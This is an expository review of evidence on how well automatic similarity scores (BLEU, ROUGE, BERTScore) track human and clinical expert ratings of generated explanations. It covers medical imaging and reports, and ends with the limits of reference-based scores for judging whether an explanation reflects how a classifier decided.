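- **e-SNLI-VE** asks whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open.
- **VCR** has questions about film scenes that require common sense, such as what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine.

| Spearman correlation | VQA-X | VCR | e-SNLI-VE | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
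| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.113 | 0.186 | 0.288 |
| BLEURT | 0.338 | 0.128 | 0.208 | 0.248 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.293 |

On VCR, the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L weren't statistically significant, which means that chance alone could explain them.

The dataset affected the correlation with people's ratings more than the choice of score did. On VQA-X, the correlations for all five scores are within 0.10 of each other, while BERTScore's correlation is 0.29 lower on VCR than on VQA-X. The researchers suggest that VCR explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. In VQA-X, if the answer is "tennis", a good explanation will probably mention rackets, and so will the reference. In VCR, a film character might drink a bottle of wine for many more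 reasons, so a good explanation is less likely to match the reference.

Noisy data may also have lowered the correlations on e-SNLI-VE. When three of the researchers labelled 100 of its items, all three agreed on only 54. A good explanation may also not resemble a poor reference, and raters gave the dataset's human-written explanations a "yes" or "weak yes" 83% of the time, compared with 91% for VQA-X.

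The correlations for all datasets together probably slightly overstate how closely the scores follow people's ratings. VQA-X explanations tended to have higher ratings and higher scores than the others, so pooling the datasets raises the correlation. BERTScore's correlations within the three datasets average 0.25, compared with 0.293 for the pooled data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Studies with newer language models cover other kinds of text, and their results vary even more. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), people marked the answers that several small language models gave to 50 statistics questions. The Kendall correlation with the marks for step-by-step explanation was 0.079 for BLEU and −0.006 for BERTScore, so BERTScore was no better than chance at picking the better explained of two answers.

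*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found a Spearman correlation of 0.22 between BLEU and human scores for comments on program code. In *MemeSense* (2025), which generates short responses to harmful memes, the correlations were 0.49 for ROUGE-L and 0.58 for BERTScore.

The correlations were higher still for legal texts. In *BenGER* (2026), people graded 45 solutions to German legal problems without knowing who or what had written them. The Pearson correlation with their grades was 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE. For the 15 solutions written by language models, BERTScore's correlation was 0.59, lower than either. Good legal solutions probably resemble each other because they have to apply particular rules to particular facts.

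The pattern was the same in *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic language models, as in *e-ViL*. BERTScore followed people's ratings better than BLEU and ROUGE did, but all three correlations were low on average and varied widely between task categories.

Correlations also depend on how much the texts differ in quality. If a sample includes gibberish, almost any score can distinguish it from good writing, but that doesn't help researchers compare two competent explanations. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient physician Galen, makes this point about its own results. In that study, BERTScore correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings, but three translations that people rated as nearly perfect had BLEU scores between 9 and 18 out of 100.

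### What a correlation of 0.3 permits

BERTScore's Spearman correlation with people's ratings in *e-ViL* is about 0.3. If scores and ratings both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a score with that correlation will put two randomly chosen explanations in the same order as the raters about 60% of the time. The rate would be about 65% at BERTScore's correlation on VQA-X and 55% at its correlation on VCR.

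The same arithmetic applies to filtering. If a developer keeps the 50 highest-scoring explanations out of 100, about 30 of them will be among the 50 that people rate highest, and the other 20 will be from the worse half. Filtering this way is better than choosing at random, but far too unreliable for deciding which explanations a doctor sees.

Even a very crude measure can reach a correlation of this size. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the number of words in an explanation had a Spearman correlation of 0.458 with people's ratings, higher than any overall correlation in the two founding studies. Word count does not measure the quality of reasoning, so a study that reports a correlation for BERTScore would be more informative if it also reported one for length.

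### Why a score can rank systems better than single explanations

Researchers often want to know which system is better on average, and a score can help with this even if it is unreliable for a single explanation. As an invented example, suppose system X is better than system Y, and X's explanations score 0.02 higher on average. Differences in wording also make both systems' scores vary, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.10.

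If we compare one explanation from each system, X will have the higher score only about 56% of the time. If we compare averages over 300 explanations each, X will have the higher average more than 99% of the time, because most of the random differences in wording cancel out, as BLEU's inventors expected.

This works only if wording affects both systems' scores alike. Suppose X also paraphrases more than Y, which lowers its score by 0.03 on every explanation. Y would then lead by 0.01 on average and win about 89% of comparisons with 300 explanations each. With 3,000 explanations, Y would win almost every time, even though X is better.

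Something similar may have happened in *e-ViL*. The table compares people's average ratings of the four systems, out of 100, with their average scores.

| | VQA-X: people | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | VCR: people | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 71.5 | 87.0 | 45.7 | 65.1 | 79.0 | 22.5 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 85.7 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 52.7 | 78.4 | 20.5 |
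| FME | 63.2 | 85.2 | 47.1 | 58.5 | 79.4 | 22.7 |

On VQA-X, BERTScore ranked the same two systems first and second as people did. ROUGE-L ranked people's least favourite system, FME, first and their favourite, e-UG, third, even though VQA-X was the dataset where ROUGE-L did best on single explanations. e-UG and RVT write with GPT-2, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text. The other two systems use an older kind of network and may have stayed closer to the phrasing of the references, which ROUGE-L rewards. BERTScore also ranked people's favourite system first on e-SNLI-VE, but on VCR both scores wrongly ranked FME first.

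In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked whether large differences between systems' scores matter to users. Crowd workers rated the labels and explanations of seven models on 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, with 500 ratings per model for each question. BLEU ranged from 18.8 to 29.0 across the models, and BLEURT from −0.82 to −0.51. Yet the models with the highest and lowest scores didn't differ significantly in people's ratings of correctness, grammar or use of common sense.

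The only two significant differences between models in explanation correctness favoured a combination of several models over two simpler ones, even though the combination didn't have the best automatic scores and the simpler models didn't have the worst. A study of 100 sentence pairs could miss a modest improvement, so the result doesn't prove that the models were equally good. But if the large gap of ten BLEU points reflected a large difference in quality, users should have noticed that difference.

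Schuff and colleagues also had the workers rate the human-written references, which ranked in the lower half on every question. A system can't get credit for writing something better than the reference under any score based on similarity to it, and this problem becomes more serious as systems improve.

Other studies give more support for using BERTScore to compare systems, although they use large language models (LLMs) as judges instead of people. *ExPO-HM* (2025) tested classifiers that explain whether a meme is hateful. BERTScore was less sensitive to small differences than five LLM judges, but it ranked the same system first. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with LLM judges' ratings of 32 system configurations.

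System-level correlations are often calculated from very few systems, which is a reason for caution. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings with people's on five models, and even a correlation of 0.67 wasn't statistically significant.

One bad system can also make a correlation look stronger. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, had people rate 1,560 explanations from 13 models. They compared the ratings with the Acceptability score, a reference-free score from a model trained to predict whether people would accept an explanation. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 for single explanations. Calculated from the averages in their paper, the correlation across the 13 models is 0.59, but it drops to 0.48 without the one model that people rated far below the rest.

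### How much can noisy ratings explain?

Defenders of the scores can reply that people's ratings are unreliable. If two raters disagree about an explanation, no score can match them both. Some crowd workers also hardly try. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses they collected because the workers had finished in under five minutes.

We can estimate how much this matters. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the texts and not the raters' errors. Even a perfect score could have a correlation with the ratings of only:

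highest possible correlation = √reliability

For informativeness in Clinciu and colleagues' study, we can use the alpha of 0.377 as a rough estimate of the reliability of a single rating. Averaging three ratings cancels some of the errors and raises reliability to:

3 × 0.377 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.377) = 0.645

The highest possible correlation is then √0.645, or about 0.80. Dividing by this figure to correct for the noise raises BERTScore's correlation from 0.37 to 0.46 and BLEU-4's from 0.13 to 0.16. The correction is approximate, partly because the researchers used medians instead of averages, but it suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between these correlations and a perfect one.

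A score can match the average of two raters' ratings more closely than the raters match each other, so their agreement isn't an upper limit on how well a score can match people's ratings. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) had two security experts rate explanations of why a program was malicious. On one of the four qualities they rated, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.815 with the experts' average.

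A better test of the noise defence is to try another method on the same ratings. In Nagarkar and colleagues' study, LLM judges came much closer to the human ratings than BLEU or BERTScore did. In *BALSAM*, an LLM judge correlated highly with people's ratings in every category. The ratings in these studies therefore contained information about quality that the reference-based scores missed.

LLM judges don't always do better. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found Spearman correlations of only 0.26 and 0.30 with human ratings for two small models. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of three judges had a statistically significant correlation with people's ratings of explanations. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) report in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that 46% of 2025 papers on text generation used an LLM judge, but only 16% compared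 the judge with people.

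## Do the scores follow experts' ratings of clinical explanations?

*Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 papers on systems that write medical text and found that 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore. Far fewer studies have compared these scores with experts' ratings of clinical explanations, and most of those covered few systems or had few raters. In several of them, the scores and the experts disagreed about which system explained best. The main evidence in the scores' favour is a 2026 study of dental scan reports, in which BLEU and ROUGE-L followed experts' preferences moderately well.

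### Chest X-ray explanations and a single clinician

The study closest to the pneumonia example is MIMIC-NLE, from 2022. Kayser and colleagues needed sentences in which a radiologist gives a reason for a diagnosis, and they looked for them in 227,827 existing reports. They took about 1.38 million sentences from the findings and impression sections and filtered them in four steps:

1. They removed sentences with anonymised details and sentences about the patient's history, recommendations or technical matters, because a system that sees only the image couldn't know these things. About a million sentences remained.
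2. CheXbert, the program that labels reports with 14 observations, marked which observations each sentence mentioned and whether it affirmed, denied or hedged them.
3. Twelve rules picked out sentences in which one observation serves as evidence for another. A sentence that mentions consolidation and pneumonia qualifies automatically. For less obvious pairs, the sentence also needs a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". This step left 43,612 sentences.
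4. Removing duplicates and X-rays without a frontal view left 38,003.

One of the researchers checked 100 of these sentences and found that 92 used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. Most of the mistakes came from CheXbert.

They then trained three systems, each with the same type of image classifier but a different text generator. RATCHET and TieNet were existing systems for captioning chest X-rays, and DPT used the language model GPT-2. A clinician looked at 50 X-rays, each with a diagnosis and four explanations in random order, one from each system and one from the radiologist. Without knowing which was which, the clinician rated how well each one explained the diagnosis, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

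| | Clinician | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' references | 3.20 | – | – | – |
| RATCHET | 2.90 | 77.6 | 4.7 | 22.2 |
| DPT | 2.66 | 77.3 | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| TieNet | 2.60 | 78.0 | 3.5 | 19.4 |

BERTScore ranked TieNet first, although the clinician rated it lowest. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L ranked RATCHET first, as the clinician did, but put TieNet above DPT. Kayser and colleagues had expected BERTScore to do better, because in *e-ViL* it had the highest overall correlation with people's ratings. They blame the equal weight that automatic scores give to most words, but BLEU and ROUGE-L do this too, so it doesn't explain why BERTScore did worse.

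The differences may also be due to chance. The three BERTScores are within 0.7 points of each other. The clinician's average ratings of DPT and TieNet differ by 0.06, or three rating points in total over 50 X-rays. RATCHET's lead over TieNet is larger, at 0.30, but it could also be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.24. With only three systems, a random ranking would put the clinician's favourite first a third of the time.

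The columns of the table also describe different samples. The automatic scores cover between 490 and 560 explanations per system, all for labels the system predicted correctly, while the clinician rated 50. The researchers also used BERTScore as one of several measures to choose each system's training settings, so it wasn't an entirely independent test of the finished systems.

### Why the references scored only 3.20

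The radiologists' own explanations averaged 3.20 out of 5. According to Kayser and colleagues, the main reason was that the clinician disagreed with the radiologists who wrote the reports, sometimes because the clinician didn't have the patient's history. Some of these explanations also described a change since an earlier X-ray, which couldn't be seen in a single image. The researchers had filtered out sentences with words such as "previous" and "increase", but their list didn't include "new".

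As a result, 48% of RATCHET's explanations, 48% of DPT's and 40% of TieNet's were rated at least as high as the reference. If the clinician preferred a system's explanation because it described only what was visible in the image, that difference from the reference would have lowered its similarity score.

Another clinician might have rated the explanations differently. In *TT-XAI* (2025), three medical specialists rated a language model's explanations for clinical cases, also from 1 to 5. The researchers compared a prompt with the full clinical text to one that also listed keywords.

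| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text only | 2.73 | 1.55 | 3.45 |
| Full text and keywords | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

One specialist gave a method an average rating of 1.55, and another gave the same method 3.45. That gap is more than six times the gap between RATCHET and TieNet. The specialists also disagreed about which method was better. The first two preferred the version with keywords, and the third slightly preferred the version without them.

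### Twelve language models and 500 medical questions

Zhou and colleagues published a much larger comparison in July 2025, using a benchmark they built called MedThink-Bench. The question about hospital-acquired pneumonia and *Staphylococcus aureus* comes from this benchmark. They chose 500 questions that need several steps of reasoning from ten existing collections, on topics from anatomy to treatment and ethics. Twelve language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned through each question and chose an answer. The texts therefore explain a model's own answer to a written question, not the output of a separate classifier.

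Medical experts gave each explanation a score between 0 and 1:

score = necessary reasoning steps that the explanation contains ÷ all necessary reasoning steps

The experts rated explanations by checking for the steps in the reference explanation, which the automatic scores also used. This should have helped the scores match the ratings, because a text that covers the reference's steps will usually resemble it. Yet BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore had Pearson correlations of −0.17 to 0.45 with the experts' ratings. A language model that graded the explanations against the same steps reached 0.68 to 0.87, so the ratings were consistent enough to predict.

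BERTScore also failed to identify the worst model. The experts' average ratings ranged from 0.453 for Med42-70B to 0.759 for MedGemma-27B, both medical models, but Med42-70B had the highest BERTScore of all twelve models, at 0.630. BLEURT did better at the top of the ranking, placing MedGemma-27B first, as the experts did.

Zhou and colleagues point out that BERTScore compares words, not chains of reasoning. They add that language models often repeat details from the question or write plausible text without sound reasoning, which keeps all the scores within a narrow range. This explains why BERTScore might fail to separate the models, but not why it ranked the worst one first. One possible reason for that ranking is length. The references are terse lists of steps, so a model that writes at length adds many words with no close match, which lowers BERTScore's precision. Extra length did not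 lower the experts' scores, which were based only on the steps that were present.

The experts' ratings also have a limitation as a guide to how well an explanation supports a label. The experts rated MedGemma-27B's explanations highest, but the model chose the correct answer only 38% of the time, while o3 chose it 69% of the time. An explanation can contain most of the right steps and still end at the wrong diagnosis, as in the pneumonia question. A doctor reading a classifier's explanation needs to know whether the reasons support the label, and a count of correct steps only partly shows this.

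### Reports that justify a given conclusion

Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, studied a task more like explaining a label. Research teams entered a shared competition with systems that had to write a report justifying physicians' answers to multiple-choice questions about a case. Experts judged the reports' coherence, clarity and diagnostic plausibility without knowing which system had written them.

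The study compared the experts' judgements with BERTScore and with two scores that turn each text into a single vector, one of which uses BioSentVec, a model trained on biomedical text. The study didn't test BLEU or ROUGE.

| System | Experts | BERTScore | General sentence similarity | BioSentVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.816 | 0.099 | 0.669 | 0.827 |
| C | 0.783 | 0.224 | 0.634 | 0.778 |
| B | 0.780 | 0.123 | 0.590 | 0.762 |

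BERTScore gave its lowest score to the system that experts rated highest. Cho and Choi conclude that similarity scores in general diverge from the quality of clinical reasoning, but their table doesn't fully support this, because both single-vector scores ranked the three systems in the same order as the experts did. That agreement could easily be luck, since a random ranking of three systems has a one in six chance of being right, but this task still provides evidence against only BERTScore of the three scores.

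In a second task, five systems received written observations from chest X-rays and had to connect them to a diagnosis. The system with the lowest BERTScore, 0.179, tied for the highest expert score, and the one with the highest BERTScore, 0.281, ranked fourth with the experts. This mismatch is weak evidence against BERTScore because the experts' scores ranged only from 0.682 to 0.694.

The expert scores are also hard to interpret. Cho and Choi acknowledge that they had few reviewers and didn't measure agreement between them. They describe the reviews as qualitative, yet report scores to three decimal places in their tables without explaining how they turned judgements into numbers.

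### Quotations as explanations of a depression label

In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) had experts rate explanations of a classifier's labels. Their systems detect whether a Reddit post shows a symptom of depression and, if it does, explain the label by quoting the relevant words from the post. One explanation quotes "feeling numb" and "hate myself".

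The researchers chose quotations partly so that they could measure overlap with the reference directly. Quoting also avoids most problems with synonyms, because the system and the reference take their words from the same post. But the system can still quote a different reason from the one in the reference. "Feeling numb" and "hate myself" share no words, so if the reference contained only one of them, a system that quoted only the other would score 0.

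In the main test, the best system for explanations was based on WT5, Narang and colleagues' method of generating the label and explanation together. It scored 0.57 on ROUGE-L and 0.54 on BLEU. Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged whether each of its 209 explanations gave evidence of a symptom, and accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of them. One explanation they rejected quoted a writer who couldn't stop thinking about someone's death, which is close in topic to suicidal thoughts but isn't evidence that the writer had any.

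Bao and colleagues don't report whether the explanations with high automatic scores were the ones that the experts accepted. The scores and the acceptance rates are all somewhat above a half, but that doesn't show that they agree on individual explanations. The experts rated only one system, so the study also can't show whether the scores rank systems correctly.

It does show how much trained experts can disagree, even about a yes-or-no question. All three accepted 86 explanations and all three rejected 25, which leaves 98, almost half, on which they were split. On average, two experts agreed 69% of the time. Given how often each of them said yes, they would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance, so the corrected agreement is roughly:

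(0.69 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.31

The experts gave these ratings after training sessions in which they discussed the criteria and practised on examples. If 0.31 is a fair estimate of the reliability of one expert's judgement, averaging all three experts' judgements would raise the reliability to about 0.57. Even a perfect automatic score could then correlate with their average judgement at only about 0.76, which is still far above the correlations found for the similarity scores in MedThink-Bench.

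### BERTScore on very short medical answers

One medical study, *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), did find a high correlation for BERTScore. 18 language models answered the same 100 medical questions in Arabic. Two final-year medical students marked the answers as correct or incorrect, except for 54 that matched the reference exactly and were automatically counted as correct. Across the 18 models, average BERTScore correlated with the percentage of correct answers (Pearson 0.80, Spearman 0.72).

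These figures provide little evidence about explanations, because the prompt called for a medical term or short phrase, typically of one to four words, with no explanation of the reasoning. A short answer has few equally good alternative wordings. The figures also compare averages over 100 answers, so they don't show how well BERTScore measures the quality of any single answer.

The models also varied widely in quality, from 6.5% correct to 87.5%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Leaving out the four strongest models lowers the Pearson correlation to about 0.57, calculated from the paper's averages. Even with all the models included, BERTScore had some large errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most correct answers (87.5%) but a lower BERTScore (60.1) than Mistral Small 3.2 (61.2), which had only 50% correct.

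The same paper tested longer texts by having the models write a doctor's closing reply to a patient in up to three sentences. Here an LLM judge, not a person, decided whether each reply was correct.

| Model | BERTScore | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 74% |

The BERTScores are almost identical, although the best of these models gave nearly four times as many correct replies as the worst. The judge may have made mistakes, but probably not enough to account for so large a difference. A diagnosis with a sentence of advice is closer in form to an explanation than a bare medical term, so these results are a better guide to how BERTScore would do on explanations.

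### Dental reports, where BLEU and ROUGE-L did better

The strongest evidence for word-overlap scores in medicine comes from *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). CBCTRepD is a system that drafts reports on cone-beam CT (CBCT) scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the teeth and jaws.

The researchers collected seven reports on each case. One was the system's draft. Radiologists at three levels of experience (novice, intermediate and senior) each wrote one without help, and another radiologist at each level edited the draft. Expert radiologists and dental clinicians then ranked the reports on each case and rated their quality. The expert radiologists also counted omissions and incorrect statements.

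The table shows Spearman correlations between these judgements and the BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. Lower numbers are better on all the experts' scales (first place is 1, for example), so a more negative correlation means the scores matched the experts' judgements more closely.

| Experts' judgement | Correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' preference | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Clinicians' rating of clinical usefulness | −0.48 to −0.49 |
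| Clinicians' rating of medical safety | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Clinicians' rating of factual consistency | −0.43 to −0.45 |
| Radiologists' count of omissions | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Radiologists' preference | −0.34 to −0.39 |
| Radiologists' count of incorrect statements | −0.32 to −0.36 |

These are moderate correlations, and most are stronger than the best one in MedThink-Bench. Wu and colleagues conclude that BLEU and ROUGE-L are useful for estimating which reports experts will prefer and how complete the reports are. Their analysis didn't include BERTScore, so it doesn't show whether BERTScore would have done better or worse.

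The correlation with incorrect statements was among the weakest, which matters because an incorrect statement is often the most dangerous fault in a short explanation. Wu and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their results, and call the link between the scores and clinicians' quality ratings relatively weak.

Their comparison of the system with intermediate radiologists supports that caution. The system's drafts had a BLEU-4 of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the radiologists' unaided reports. But the expert radiologists found the intermediate radiologists' reports more useful, rating them 2.42 on average and the system's drafts 2.91, on a scale where lower is better.

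Wu and colleagues suggest that standard phrases raised the system's scores. The reference reports tend to open with almost the same sentence, saying that the scan shows the condition of the sinuses, jaws and teeth. The system learned to write this sentence, and radiologists who edited its drafts often kept it. In one example, the patient had a cyst-like lesion in the upper jaw. The system's report began with the standard sentence but gave the size of the lesion as 11.5 × 10.5 mm, where the reference had 20.4 × 9.9 mm. A novice radiologist left out the standard sentence and gave a more accurate size, about 19 × 11 mm. This better measurement added almost no matching words to the novice's report, compared with the many that the system gained from the standard sentence.

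### Why dental reports may differ from short explanations

A long dental report may list a lesion, several impacted teeth, old root fillings and inflamed sinuses. If a radiologist misses three of these, the words describing them are missing too, so BLEU and ROUGE-L fall. This would explain why the scores followed omissions better than incorrect statements. An explanation of one label, by contrast, may contain only one or two signs, and the important question is usually whether they are right.

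But length can't be the whole explanation, because the scores have done badly on other radiology reports. In *MRScore* (2024), BERTScore had a statistically significant correlation with people's ratings of radiology reports, but BLEU-4 and other word-overlap scores did not. *How Well Do Multi-modal LLMs Interpret CT Scans?* (2024) found only weak correlations between traditional scores and clinicians' grading of descriptions of CT findings. One model's descriptions often scored zero on BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, so those scores couldn't separate its good descriptions from its bad ones.

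The dental reports were also unusually uniform, because they all came from one hospital and the researchers had standardised the format of the references. When everyone describes an impacted tooth in the same words, a difference in wording is more likely to mean a difference in content. MIMIC-NLE's references also came from a single collection, but they are individual sentences that radiologists wrote freely.

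A third likely cause is the wide range of skill among the writers, which also raised correlations for the Arabic answers. Novices scored 0.07 on BLEU-4 and senior radiologists scored 0.36. The edited drafts strengthen this effect because they had more of the standard wording and fewer omissions than unaided reports. The correlation can't show which of these two differences raised the scores.

The experts also compared reports on the same scan, which removes differences between easy and difficult cases. BERTScore did better with this kind of comparison in Xu and colleagues' study of chest X-ray reports. Researchers who test explanations could likewise have clinicians compare several explanations of each case.

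### Credit for details that the system couldn't know

Overlap with an expert's text can also come from information that the system never had. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) studied the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The researchers checked the facts in the doctors' summaries against the model's input and found no support for most of them. They then measured how far each generated summary agreed with the doctor's on supported and unsupported facts separately, and correlated this agreement with the automatic scores.

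| | Agreement on supported facts | Agreement on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, general model | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| BLEU-4, general model | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, medical model | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, medical model | −0.06 | 0.36 |

Both scores followed agreement on unsupported facts more closely than agreement on supported facts. BERTScore did too for the general model, but for the medical model it correlated about equally with both kinds of agreement. If the input really lacked a fact, a model could match it only by guessing, perhaps from what such summaries usually contain.

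References in MIMIC-NLE that mention an earlier X-ray create the same incentive. Suppose a radiologist who has seen last week's image writes "New right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia". A system that has only today's image gets a BLEU-4 of 0.882 if it writes the same sentence without "new", and a perfect score of 1 if it adds "new" as a guess.

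## Does agreement with a reference show how the classifier decided?

No. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore compare an explanation with a person's reason for the label, and nothing that the classifier computed enters the calculation.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to every measure that checks explanations against what people already know. That knowledge is independent of the model, so agreement with it provides no information about how the model works. A high score can therefore be evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

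The reference may not even show how the radiologist decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. The paper argues that a language model deserves credit for writing a plausible reason, but not for explaining the decision.

### A classifier that relies on a marker

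Chest X-rays usually carry a small marker, such as the letter L or R, to show the patient's left or right side. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network can use details like this to identify where an X-ray was taken. Their network identified the correct hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from two large American institutions, and the side markers were among the features that influenced it.

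This matters because 34.2% of X-rays in one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the other. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third place.

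The researchers also deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. Classifiers trained on data in which one hospital had ten times the rate of the other did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than classifiers trained on equal rates, but not on X-rays from the third. This suggests that the classifiers trained on unequal rates had learned to use the hospital as a clue, although the researchers couldn't establish every cause of the differences between hospitals.

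Other classifiers use similar shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that systems for detecting COVID-19 relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A classifier that detects the drain will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

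Suppose the classifier in the pneumonia example has learned to recognise one hospital's marker and labels most X-rays with that marker as pneumonia. This patient does have pneumonia, so the label is correct. The table compares two explanations with the radiologist's reference.

| Explanation | True of the image? | True of the classifier? | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumonia | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
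| The film marker is typical of a hospital with many pneumonia cases | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0 |

The false account of the decision gets a perfect score, and so would the same sentence from a system whose classifier actually used the consolidation. As with the two explanations of why the girl is happy, a better measure of meaning wouldn't help distinguish the two cases.

A system can easily produce the first explanation without using the consolidation to choose its label. The text generator receives the image features, which may contain information about the consolidation even if the classifier gives it no weight. The generator has also learned from thousands of radiologists' sentences what usually accompanies the word "pneumonia". Those sentences never give a marker as a reason for the diagnosis, so training the generator to imitate them makes it less likely to mention one.

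### Good scores without access to the classifier

A generator can score well while knowing little about the classifier. *e-ViL* trained the language model GPT-2 to write explanations from the question and answer, without the image. On VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes, GPT-2 had a BERTScore of 78.9. The system that people rated highest, e-UG, had access to the image and scored 79.0.

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, went further and removed inputs from e-UG itself. The e-UG generator normally receives the question, the predicted answer and the internal features from which the system computed that answer. In one version, Ambsdorf withheld the features, so the generator had no access to how the system reached its answer. In another, the generator received only the answer.

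| Input to the generator | VQA-X: METEOR | VQA-X: BERTScore | e-SNLI-VE: METEOR | e-SNLI-VE: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and features | 20.6 | 86.4 | 19.2 | 81.6 |
| Question and answer | 21.6 | 86.6 | 19.2 | 81.2 |
| Answer only | 18.0 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 75.0 |

Without the features, the scores hardly changed, and on VQA-X they rose slightly. But the explanations could get worse. In one example, the task was to decide whether a picture of a person on a horse fitted the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette." The full version generated the correct explanation that nobody can ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The version without features generated the explanation that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

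The answer alone was much less useful on e-SNLI-VE, which has only three possible answers, than on VQA-X, which has 3,129. An answer like "surfing" suggests most of the explanation, and so does a diagnosis. Researchers who report a similarity score for clinical explanations could therefore also report the score of a generator given only the diagnosis.

### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose the classifier mistakes the same patient's pneumonia for a pneumothorax. The only reference still explains pneumonia. "Right lower lobe consolidation is consistent with pneumothorax" makes no medical sense, but its ROUGE-1 is 0.875 because it differs from the reference by one word. "A thin line near the right apex suggests pneumothorax" scores only 0.118. If the classifier responded to that line, the second explanation would be far more useful, because a doctor could look at the top of the lung and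 recognise the line as a fold of skin.

Writing more references is impractical. Rio-Torto and colleagues point out that researchers would need one for every combination of correct and incorrect predictions, and that each classifier makes different mistakes. Most studies therefore score only the explanations of correct labels.

Scoring explanations only for correctly classified cases creates a problem when researchers compare systems. A system that gets only the easy cases right is scored only on those cases, which may also be easier to explain. Restricting the comparison to cases that every system gets right doesn't solve this, because the weakest system then limits which cases are scored.

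*e-ViL* responds with a combined score:

combined score = task accuracy × average explanation score for correct answers

Multiplying the explanation score by the system's accuracy is the same as giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero and averaging over all the cases. On VQA-X, people rated RVT's explanations slightly above PJ-X's (67.1 to 65.4), but RVT answered only 68.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for PJ-X. Their combined scores are about 46 and 50, so PJ-X ranks higher. Combining the scores this way prevents a system from ranking first because it gave good explanations for a few easy answers.

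The combined score also does not show why a system scored low. A system with 80% accuracy and an explanation score of 50 gets the same 40 as one with 50% accuracy and an explanation score of 80, although their developers have different problems to fix. Nor does the combined score measure faithfulness, which *e-ViL* leaves to future work, so the classifier that relied on the marker would get full credit whenever its label was correct.

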